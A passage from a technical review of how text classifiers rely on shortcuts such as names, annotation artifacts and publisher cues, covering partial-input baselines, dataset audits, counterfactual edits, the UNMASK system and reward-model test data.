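| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6 | 6.1 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 4.9 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

The weak penalty reduced ACAC by 4 points and raised pooled accuracy by 0.6 points, though that gain is no larger than the variation between seeds. The strong penalty cut ACAC from 18.6 to 4.9 but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

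The strong penalty's ACAC is also misleading, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. Freeman's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points and Sandler's raised it on positive reviews by 5.1, so both names pushed the model towards answering "positive". Ignoring signs, the average effect is 10 points at λ = 100 and 6 at λ = 75. The weaker penalty is better on this measure and also gives higher accuracy, although the stronger one has the better ACAC. ACAC should therefore always be reported with the separate results for each class. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT may have learned different associations for the two actors in pretraining.

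IRM needs environments in which the link between the name and the label differs. News from different years might provide them, since the share of items about Donald Trump that are real changes over time. But Grunenwald and colleagues report that earlier tests of IRM on text had mixed results, and that it worked better when researchers built the environments to expose a known bias. Someone who does not yet suspect a name may not know how to divide the data.

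### From planted names to natural ones

A planted name is in some ways easier to detect than one that occurs naturally. Researchers insert it independently of the rest of the text, whereas a minister's name, for example, tends to appear with words about a scandal involving that minister. A masking test that finds planted names could still miss a natural one, because the classifier may make the same prediction from those other words when the name is masked.

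The ActorCorr setting may also exaggerate how strongly names affect a classifier. GPT-2 read only two sentences of each review, and such short extracts offer less evidence of the reviewer's opinion, so the name can influence the prediction more. GPT-2 classified 77 per cent of the extracts with the original names correctly. Bastings and colleagues trained BERT on the original IMDB reviews, and it was right for 93.5 per cent, though the models also differ.

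Larger models do not always resist shortcuts better. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, inserted the word "honestly" more often into Yelp reviews with high ratings, then reversed the pattern in a second test set. Macro F1 was lower on the reversed set than on an ordinary test set by 31 points for BERT, 4 for Llama 2 7B, 10 for Llama 3 8B and 56 for Llama 2 13B. The 56-point drop was not statistically significant, which suggests that results varied greatly between training runs. A single run of a large model is therefore weak evidence of whether it relies on a shortcut.

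Zhou and colleagues also planted a shortcut based on the type of a name. They began each review with a sentence naming the country or city where it was supposedly written, and used countries more often at high ratings. None of the places in the test set had appeared in training, yet BERT's macro F1 fell from 65 to 32 per cent when they reversed the pattern. The three Llama models lost 2 to 7 points. An entity-disjoint split would not reveal such a shortcut, and placeholders such as [country] and [city] would leave it intact. The shortcut is therefore a useful second control for any test that hides only identity.

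Results from a classifier trained on planted examples are also weak evidence about a language model that answers from a prompt alone, because any associations the language model has with a name come from elsewhere. The methods for finding shortcuts may work differently on such a model too. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that the quality of importance scores differed significantly between models trained for a particular dataset and instruction-following models used without such training.

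Some evidence suggests that models rely too much on names even when no one has planted a shortcut. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses importance scores to choose which parts of a text to change, and lists over-reliance on named entities among the recurring patterns in the resulting failures. But in natural cases like these, the full set of shortcuts is unknown, so there is no way to count how many others a method missed.

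The most informative control uses the same classifier and collection as the real test, and plants names that vary in how often they appear and how consistently they occur with one label. It should include a name with no link to any label, to measure how often the method flags a name wrongly. If the method finds a name planted in 250 reviews but misses one planted in 25 reviews, its failure to flag a senator who appears in 40 headlines is weak evidence that the classifier isn't using the senator's name as a shortcut.

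## Giving the model only part of the input, and auditing datasets

Planting names tests whether a method can find a known shortcut. To look for unknown shortcuts, researchers can train a classifier, called a partial-input baseline, on a part of the input that should not be enough for the task. If it does much better than guessing, that part must contain clues to the label. Examples include the Only setting for experiencers and the names-only input in relation extraction.

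### Judging a hypothesis without its premise

Partial-input baselines became widely known through natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it can't be true, and neutral if it could be true or false.

For the dataset SNLI, crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one hypothesis for each label. One caption was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". For entailment, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock". For neutral, the worker wrote that she was selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and for contradiction, that she was "not taking money for any of her sticks". Any of these hypotheses could be true or false with a different caption,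 so a classifier should need both the caption and the hypothesis, but a hypothesis-only baseline is given only the hypothesis.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis. It classified 67.0 per cent of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most frequent label. On MultiNLI, which adds fiction, letters and telephone calls, it scored 53.9 and 52.3 per cent on the two test sets, compared with about 35 per cent for the most frequent label.

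Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, which uses development data.

| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | Crowd workers | 69.0 | 34.3 |
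| MultiNLI | 425,000 | Crowd workers | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | 150,000 | Templates | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | Automatic word replacement | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | Automatic generation | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | School science questions | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | 10,000 | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | 10,000 | Simplified captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | Adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
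| DPR | 3,400 | Pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The network did better than always guessing the most frequent label on six datasets. Its relative gains were largest on the two that crowd workers wrote, about 101 per cent on SNLI and 57 per cent on MultiNLI, compared with 32 per cent on SPR.

### Where the clues come from

Gururangan and colleagues found signs that crowd workers, who have to write many sentences quickly, relied on a few convenient habits. For entailment, workers made the caption more general, turning a dog into an "animal" or an exact number into "at least". For neutral, they added a reason or a purpose. For contradiction, they used words such as "nobody" and "never", or wrote that the person in the photograph was asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also predicted contradiction, probably because many of the photographs show dogs. Length was also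 a clue, since half of neutral hypotheses had at least nine tokens, while 60 per cent of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example paired a caption about two dogs running through a field with an entailed hypothesis about "animals outdoors" and a neutral one about puppies running "to catch a stick".

Poliak and colleagues counted how often each word occurred with each label. In SNLI, all 52 uses of "Nobody" in their count were in contradictions, as were 88 per cent of the 108 uses of "sleeping". But even the most revealing words are fairly rare, so a score of 67 per cent must come from many different clues.

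Automatic methods of building datasets also leave clues to the label. FN+ contains hypotheses in which a program replaced one word, and a bad replacement could produce a sentence like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 100 hypotheses that their network had labelled correctly. Of the 50 labelled as entailed, 88 per cent were grammatical, compared with 20 per cent of the 50 labelled as not entailed. The network could apparently use bad grammar as a sign that a hypothesis was not entailed.

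Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only these hypotheses reach high accuracy. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share patterns that differ from those in SNLI.

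A hypothesis-only classifier can use facts about the world as well as artifacts of the dataset. For example, SPR includes the hypothesis "Experts were sentient", which is true whatever the premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias from quirks of the data. A high score on SPR therefore shows that many of its pairs can be classified without the premise, but not that the researchers made the dataset badly.

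Some baselines use none of the text. In several recent benchmarks, the goal is to identify the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows that where few failures have a real decisive step, choosing the last step every time is almost always right, because the label usually marks where the agent gave up. In one benchmark, replaying the attempt confirmed a decisive step for only 11.1 per cent of failures, and on those failures, rules based on position did little better than chance.

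### A high score does not show that the full model uses the clue

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three classifiers that read both sentences. They divided the SNLI test set into Easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and Hard pairs, which it had got wrong. The best of the three, DIIN, classified 93.4 per cent of the Easy pairs correctly but only 72.7 per cent of the Hard ones. They concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts in the hypothesis".

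The figures don't show how heavily DIIN relied on the clues the baseline learned. A classifier that had learned only those clues would score close to zero on the Hard pairs, so DIIN must have used many of the premises. The Hard pairs may also be more difficult for other reasons, such as ambiguous wording.

The division also reverses what a clue predicts in the Hard part. Poliak and colleagues counted 31 uses of "no", 26 of them in contradictions. If the baseline predicts "contradiction" whenever the word appears, those 26 pairs go into the Easy part and the other 5 into the Hard part, where "no" never accompanies a contradiction. The Hard part is therefore a shifted test set, and a classifier can lose points on it even if it gives the clue only a little weight.

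It helps to count what the full classifier loses as well as what it gains. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies how well language models locate an agent's mistake, uses the identity

accuracy of full model − accuracy of baseline = gains − losses.

The gains are cases that only the full model gets right, and the losses are cases that only the baseline gets right. For DIIN, the gains are 72.7 per cent of the 33.0 per cent that the baseline got wrong, or 24.0 points. The losses are 6.6 per cent of the other 67.0 per cent, or 4.4 points. The difference is 19.6, which matches 86.5 − 67.0 = 19.5 apart from rounding. A score on the Hard part reflects only the gains.

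Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether full-input models ignore the premise. They took pairs that a partial-input baseline labelled correctly and edited the premise so that a different label became correct. In the bamboo example, one could change the caption to say that a woman is giving her sticks away. The hypothesis that she is not taking money for them would then follow, but a model that relies on the word "not" would still answer "contradiction". Srikanth and Rudinger found that the full-input models used the premise to override strong clues in the rest of the input.

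A partial-input classifier has to use such clues because it has nothing else. A full-input classifier can learn something better from the same data, but it doesn't always do so. Srikanth and Rudinger used one model, RoBERTa, and two datasets, whereas *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks, datasets and ways of using a model. It concludes that full-input models may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

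### A low score does not show that the data are clean

A shortcut may also be invisible in either part of the input on its own. Suppose that a collection contains equal numbers of four kinds of headline:

| | Budget | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Senator | anger | joy |
| Governor | joy | anger |

A classifier that reads only the politician or only the topic is right half the time. One that reads both can memorise the four combinations and get everything right without learning anything about emotions. The Only setting would therefore not show that the experiencer can be part of a shortcut.

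*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with artificial data and with pairs from SNLI. The hypothesis "A boy is crying" occurs with different labels, so it reveals little about the label on its own. The word "camera" in a premise also reveals little, because workers wrote one hypothesis for each label for every premise. But in the paper's examples, a crying child in the hypothesis and a camera in the premise together go with contradiction, presumably because people usually smile for photographs. One of these premises is "A girl shows a small child her camera", which doesn't rule out that a boy is crying. A classifier could still give the expected label from the words "camera" and "crying".

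A low score can also mean that the baseline learned nothing. On four of the ten datasets, Poliak and colleagues' network gave every hypothesis the most frequent label, much as RoBERTa seems to have done in most of Oberländer and colleagues' Only experiments. These four are the smallest datasets, with 10,000 pairs or fewer. One is SICK, and Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap strongly predicted its labels. Detecting overlap requires both sentences, but negation should be visible in the hypothesis alone, so the network may have had too few examples to learn that cue.

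### A fake-news corpus with scores of 99 per cent

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited ISOT, a collection of news articles on which many published classifiers reach 99 per cent accuracy. ISOT contains 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising the publisher, without judging whether a story is true.

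Verma, an independent researcher who has released his code, removed three cues. The first was each article's subject field. Real articles have the subjects "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and fake ones have six others, so a classifier that read only this field made no mistakes. The second was the news agency's name, "(Reuters)", which appears in 99.21 per cent of the real articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones, usually after the city at the start. Verma deleted this opening and every other mention of the agency. The third was duplication, with 19.4 per cent of the test articles also appearing word for word in the training set.

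The next table shows F1 for fake articles. In every row except the first, the classifier was logistic regression on the words and word pairs of the title and body.

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.000 |
| Title and body, nothing removed | 0.9935 |
| Agency name removed | 0.9886 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Agency name and duplicates removed | 0.9814 |

The drop of 1.21 points, from 0.9935 to 0.9814, comes from removing two cues, not all three as the abstract says. The classifier that scored 0.9935 already had no access to the third, the subject field.

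Removing the publisher's name alone lowered the score by only half a point, even though the name separates the two classes almost perfectly. The classifier can use other words instead. Real articles mention weekdays and use the word "said" more often, while fake ones contain web phrases such as "featured image". When Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, F1 was still 0.926. With only 543 training articles, it was 0.933.

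He removed only one agency name, "Reuters". The twenty words with the largest weights still include "getty", from Getty Images photo credits, as well as "obama" and "hillary". Deleting the top 50 words, including these three, lowered F1 by 1.5 points. So the names are not necessary for a high score, but the original classifier may well have relied on them. An audit for name shortcuts would have to mask all the names and test the classifier on familiar names with different labels.

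### What happened on other news

After removing the agency name and duplicates, Verma also tested classifiers on later articles and on subjects missing from the training set. For the test on new subjects, he trained on US political news from Reuters and three kinds of fake article, then tested on world news from Reuters and the other three kinds of fake article. The table compares the best of four linear classifiers with DistilBERT. Only 11 or 12 per cent of the articles in the two new test sets were fake, compared with 46 per cent after a random split, so the table also gives F1 after Verma restored the original share of fake articles.

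| Test articles | Linear, F1 | Linear, F1 at 46% fake | DistilBERT, F1 | DistilBERT, F1 at 46% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Later dates | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| New subjects | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.259 | 0.689 |

The share of fake articles matters because precision depends on it. If a classifier finds a proportion r of the fake articles, wrongly flags a proportion f of the real ones, and a proportion s of all articles are fake, then

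precision = rs / (rs + f(1 − s)).

On new subjects, the linear classifier had a recall of r = 0.95 and a false positive rate of f = 0.055, calculated from its precision. Its precision is 0.70 when the share of fake articles is s = 0.119, but would be 0.94 at s = 0.461. Most of the fall in F1 from 0.991 to 0.807 therefore comes from the smaller share of fake articles.

Verma puts the real loss at 5.2 points of average precision. Average precision is computed from precision at different cutoffs, so it also depends on the share of fake articles, though Verma treats it as if it didn't. AUROC doesn't depend on that share, and it fell only from 0.9995 to 0.987.

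DistilBERT did far worse, labelling about 77 per cent of the real articles on new subjects as fake, although its F1 on development data from the familiar subjects was 0.9995. The failure recurred with five random seeds. Verma attributes it to DistilBERT having learned the publishers' style more thoroughly than the linear classifier had. But the real articles in this test still came from Reuters, so a classifier that recognised Reuters by its style should have labelled them real. It seems more likely that DistilBERT had learned to associate real news with US politics.

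The last test used the 1,267 test items of LIAR, a collection of short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The three classifiers that Verma tried had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. All three were less accurate than always answering "real", which is right 56.4 per cent of the time.

These results strongly suggest that a score of 99 per cent on ISOT is poor evidence that a classifier can detect false claims elsewhere. They don't show how much of the failure comes from the change of source, because the texts also differ in length. LIAR's statements average 18 words, while ISOT's articles average 415. Verma acknowledges this and recommends repeating the test on whole articles from another collection.

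### Category names in synthetic patents

Masking a suspected cue sometimes changes little. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) found this with patents in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* They had 165 real patents to train a classifier on 64 categories of assistive technology, such as "Cochlear Implants", and asked language models to write more for given categories. With the synthetic texts, the micro F1 of BERT-for-Patents, a BERT model pretrained on patents, rose from 0.120 to 0.702.

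The language models may have copied the category names from their instructions into the texts. Between 79 and 91 per cent of the synthetic texts mentioned a category name, compared with 50 per cent of the real ones. A classifier might then have learned to match names instead of recognising inventions.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney replaced all 64 names and their common plurals with the same placeholder, in both the training and test texts, and trained again. Micro F1 was 0.109 without the synthetic texts and 0.654 with them, a gain of 0.545. The gain was 0.582 before the names were replaced, so 94 per cent of it remained. The categories that improved most were also not the ones whose names the language models overused. Exact names evidently explain little of the gain, although paraphrases of them remained in the texts.

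It is less clear whether the gain comes from the synthetic texts at all. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney repeated the 165 real patents until the training set was equally large, micro F1 reached 0.678. So only 0.024 of the original gain is due to the new texts, and masking lowered the score by twice as much. Testing whether this smaller advantage survives masking would require masking the repeated patents too, because half of the real patents also contain category names.

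A second check is less reassuring than it looks. They removed the category names from the instructions, generated new texts and obtained a micro F1 of 0.593, compared with 0.693 for the same language model with the names. They describe this as keeping 86 per cent of the gain, but that figure is the ratio of the two scores. About 83 per cent of the gain over the baseline of 0.120 remains. The score of 0.593 is also lower than the one they got by repeating the real patents.

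### What an audit should report

An audit should define the cue precisely enough for others to remove it in the same way. For example, "every mention of Reuters, and the city before it at the start of an article" is more precise than "publisher names". For names of people, the definition should state which aliases and kinds of description the audit covered.

It should also give the cue's coverage, which is the share of texts with each label that contain it. Coverage shows how well a classifier could do with the cue alone, but it doesn't predict how much performance will change when the cue is removed. For example, the Reuters tag appears in nearly all the real articles, but removing it hardly affected performance.

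Auditors should compare scores with and without the cue on the same texts and split, over several training runs. If the claim is about an improvement, as with the patents, they have to remove the cue from the comparison as well. They should also report whether they retrained the classifier after removing the cue.

Finally, an audit needs to include a test on data from another source, with the model's score compared to the score from always giving the same answer on that data. The new texts should be similar in length and kind to the original ones, because otherwise a low score is hard to interpret. For fake news, the ideal test data would include true and false stories from the same publisher. Verma suggests using articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected, since the outlet's house style would then appear with both labels.

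## Editing one feature at a time to show that the model uses it

To test whether a classifier relies on a cue, researchers make a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of a text but keeps the correct label the same. They run the classifier on both versions, and if its answer changes, something in the edit caused the change. It isn't enough to find that the cue is associated with a label, or that the classifier answers differently on texts with and without the cue. If it predicts anger more often for headlines that mention a senator, those headlines may simply be angrier.

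### Different names in the same sentence

The simplest edit swaps one name for another. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, tried this on a model that scores toxicity from 0 to 1 and one that scores sentiment from −1 to +1. "I hate Justin Timberlake" had a toxicity score of 0.90, and "I hate Rihanna" had 0.69. But the sentiment model rated the Rihanna sentence as more negative, at −0.60 compared with −0.30 for the Timberlake sentence.

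For a larger test, they took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun such as "he" or "she" with the names of controversial public figures. If f(x) is the score of the original comment and f(xₙ) its score with name n, the sensitivity to that name is

average over comments of f(xₙ) − f(x).

Some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring name in the same comment averaged 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment. The sentiment scale is twice as long, so the gaps are 10 to 12 per cent of the toxicity scale and 18 to 21 per cent of the sentiment scale. That is a smaller difference than in the raw scores, from which Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the sentiment model is much more sensitive to names. The gap also grows with the number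 of names tried, so it is a poor measure for comparing studies.

Small changes in score matter most near the cutoff for calling a comment toxic. If A is the set of comments above the cutoff before the swap and B the set after it, their Jaccard distance is

1 − (number in both A and B) / (number in A or B).

This distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the cutoff. Prabhakaran and colleagues read it as roughly the share of toxic comments that could lose the label, but it somewhat overstates that share because it also counts comments that gain the label. Suppose 100 comments are above the cutoff before the swap, 100 are above it after, and 80 are above it both times. Only 20 per cent of the original 100 lose the label, but the distance is 1 − 80/120, or 0.33.

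The test assumes that the name shouldn't matter, which is false for "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", where the name carries the meaning. The researchers argue that averages over varied comments still reveal bias. The method also works for words other than names. *Automated Ableism* (2023) used the same measures and found that adding certain terms for people with disabilities lowered the scores given by two sentiment tools, VADER and TextBlob, by 0.25 and 0.21.

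### Politicians and renamed characters

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. They asked seven language models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the person. They left out sentences that a new name would make false, such as one about "US President Donald Trump", and wrote a male and a female version of each remaining sentence.

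They measured inconsistency by entropy. If q is the share of names for which a model gives a particular answer to a sentence, the entropy is

− sum over answers of q ln q.

It is zero if the model gives the same answer for every name, and 0.50 if the model answers "neutral" for 80 per cent of the names and "negative" for 20 per cent.

All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. The models tended to give more positive answers for left-wing and centrist politicians and more negative ones for right-wing and far-right politicians. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and stronger in large models than in smaller versions of the same models.

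As a control, Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician that fitted the same gender, birth year and country. The political pattern largely disappeared, inconsistency fell, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. They conclude that political associations are the main source of the bias. But an invented name removes a politician's fame and personal history along with the politics, so the control shows more generally that information learned about real people affects the models' predictions. With the invented names, the models still rated women slightly higher and people with Russian or non-Western names lower.

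These models are a few generations old, but changing names also affects newer ones. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark on recognising mock politeness, renamed the characters in 508 multiple-choice questions but kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue. DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Qwen3.8 models and a smaller base model lost 3.54 to 9.74 points of accuracy, or about 18 to 49 questions. Another model, CPR, kept its overall accuracy, though gains and losses on individual questions may have cancelled out.

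### How much would any edit have changed?

When editing a feature changes a model's answer, the cause may be the change of wording rather than the feature itself. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1 per cent of its answers. The difference is not statistically significant, so most of the apparent gender effect may be a reaction to any change of wording.

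They therefore recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase of the same text that changes about the same share of its tokens. For each text, they calculate how much the edit changes the answer probabilities and subtract how much the paraphrase changes them. Probabilities are more informative than final answers because they show changes that leave the answer the same, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85.

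Yang and colleagues used this method to reexamine an earlier study that had found medical models to be sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at a threshold of 5 per cent. But they also used it to find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so the method can detect real effects.

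The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose that swapping a senator's name changes the label of 15 in 100 headlines, and paraphrasing also changes 15. If the paraphrases move headlines towards and away from anger about equally often, while the swaps nearly always move them away from it, her name affects the labels even though the counts are equal. Consistent differences between political camps, like those that Elbouanani and colleagues found, are therefore better evidence of bias than inconsistent labels alone.

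### Searching for features to edit

All of these tests start from a feature that somebody already suspects. UNMASK, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava, also looks for the features. On the inference dataset MultiNLI (MNLI), it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 sentence pairs without their labels, in batches of 40. From each batch it proposes up to five surface patterns, each with a line of Python code that is true or false for any pair. One such rule is true if the hypothesis contains "never", "no", "not" or another word from a fixed list.
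2. The system runs each rule on the pairs it came from. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the rule fits its description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if it doesn't. The system also merges near-duplicates.
3. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data remove rules with no reliable link to a label, and the system keeps the ten best.
4. A screen keeps a feature only if the classifier wrongly chooses the associated label more often when the feature is present.
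5. GPT-4o edits pairs so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. The code checks that the feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the expected answer. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
6. The system measures how the edits change the classifier's predictions.

The measured effect is

Δp = p(associated label after the edit) − p(associated label before it).

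If removing "never" lowers the probability of contradiction from 0.90 to 0.82, Δp is −0.08, or −8 points. Ravuru and Srivastava count a feature as confirmed if the average drop is more than 3 points and the p-value is below 0.01.

GPT-4o generated 625 candidate patterns, and 172 were left going into the statistical tests. All ten selected features then passed the screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, so only the edits distinguished between them.

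### Nine features for BERT, six for RoBERTa

The next table lists the ten features, with the number of edited pairs and the average effect in points. These appear to be the effects on BERT, because the effects on RoBERTa were below 3 points for the features confirmed only for BERT.

| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Effect | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
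| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of all words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
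| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

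Removing "no" or "none" from hypotheses in the seventh row clearly lowered BERT's probability of contradiction but hardly changed RoBERTa's. This difference is the most convincing result because both classifiers received the same edited pairs, so flawed edits would have affected both.

BERT may still use the feature in the last row. The feature's average effect is larger than that of two features they confirmed for BERT. It failed the test because only 27 edited pairs were available, and they calculate that a test with so few pairs had a 34 per cent chance of detecting such an effect.

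UNMASK was also applied to two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, using BERT and a single training run. The selected features were words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Only five features on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average effects were −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 points on IMDB.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words are legitimate evidence, not a shortcut. In one appendix they say that the models "have learned to ignore" these words, but the result shows only that BERT doesn't need the particular words removed. An edit that removes "terrible" must leave the review negative, so the classifier can still use other negative words. A classifier that ignored words like "terrible" would probably be bad at judging sentiment.

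### Retraining with the confirmed features

The same rules can help repair a classifier. In one method, a simple model's only input is which rules are true, and training multiplies its probabilities by the main classifier's, then rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose there are two labels, the simple model gives entailment 0.8 because many words overlap, and the main classifier gives each label 0.5. The combined probability of entailment is 0.8. The loss is 0.22 if entailment is right and 1.61 if it is wrong, so the main classifier learns most from pairs in which the overlap is misleading.

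HANS is a challenge set of such pairs. "The minister thanked the senator" has the same words as "The senator thanked the minister", but doesn't follow from it. Ordinary BERT was right for 52.4 per cent of HANS, because it answered "entailment" almost every time. The method above, with extra weight for rare combinations of feature and label, raised BERT's accuracy to 65.0 per cent and RoBERTa's from 74.5 to 78.6 per cent. On the three kinds of pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow, BERT's accuracy rose from 10 to 55 per cent, from 1 to 19 per cent and from 5 to 35 per cent, so it still got most pairs of the second and third kinds wrong.

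A simpler search gives much of the same gain. With the unweighted method, BERT reached 63.8 per cent using UNMASK's features and 60.5 per cent using the ten single words most closely associated with labels. The 60.5 per cent figure comes from only one training run.

### Identity terms in toxic comments

CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with notes on which of eight identities each comment mentions, such as Muslim, black or female. Because toxic comments often mention some of these identities, a classifier can learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the 16 combinations of identity and label. Ordinary BERT classified 92.6 per cent of all comments correctly, but only 59.0 per cent of toxic comments that mention Christians, its worst group.

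UNMASK had no access to the identity notes, but its ten rules included words for six of the eight identities. Removing these words lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained only the last layer of each classifier on samples balanced between labels, both with and without each feature. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.8 per cent for BERT and from 55.7 to 72.1 per cent for RoBERTa, while BERT's overall accuracy fell to 91.0 per cent. An earlier study had reached 70.1 per cent using identity labels from people, so automatic rules seem to work about as well for raising worst-group accuracy.

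However, the strongest confirmed feature was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", with an effect of −67 points. Insults are evidence of toxicity, just as "terrible" is evidence of a bad review. The edits can show that a classifier relies on a word, but not whether it should. Yang and colleagues also distinguish sensitivity from inappropriate use.

Reducing a classifier's reliance on identity terms can make it wrongly flag fewer harmless comments that mention a group, but also miss more toxic ones. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the multiplication method on CivilComments, UNMASK's features gave higher accuracy than three simpler sets of features in all eight groups of harmless comments, but lower accuracy in all eight groups of toxic comments.

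### Data for judging reward models

A reward model scores the quality of a language model's answers, and developers use these scores in training. RewardBench2 tests reward models with prompts whose answers are marked as chosen or rejected. Ravuru and Srivastava ran only UNMASK's discovery and statistical tests on RewardBench2's six subsets, so the results describe the data and don't show that any reward model relies on the features found. Precision is the share of answers with a feature that have the outcome associated with it.

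| Subset | Feature | Associated outcome | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 | 0.82 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | chosen | 25.5 | 0.89 |
| Safety | Request for personal information and a refusal | chosen | 161 | 1.00 |
| Math | An offer to help solve the problem step by step | chosen | 22.7 | 0.86 |
| Factuality | Section headings | chosen | 2.83 | 0.47 |
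| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | chosen | 3.60 | 0.53 |

A precision of 0.47 can still indicate an association, because most answers are rejected. The precision and the odds ratio together imply that only about 24 per cent of the Factuality answers without headings were chosen. In the sixth subset, Precise_IF, none of the 95 candidate features was significant.

Some of these associations may not be shortcuts. For example, refusing is often the right response to a request for somebody's personal information. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the Harry Potter names to annotation noise on one topic, but the names may be correct answers if a prompt asks for the name of a house.

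*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to change one attribute, such as length or sentiment, and comparing the scores. But GPT-4o also corrected typos without being asked. In one example, it rewrote a film review full of typos that began with "It" so that the review no longer started with a vowel. The reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the reward. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again. This third version had no typos either, and its reward was also −5.6, so comparing the two rewritten versions gives the right effect, zero.

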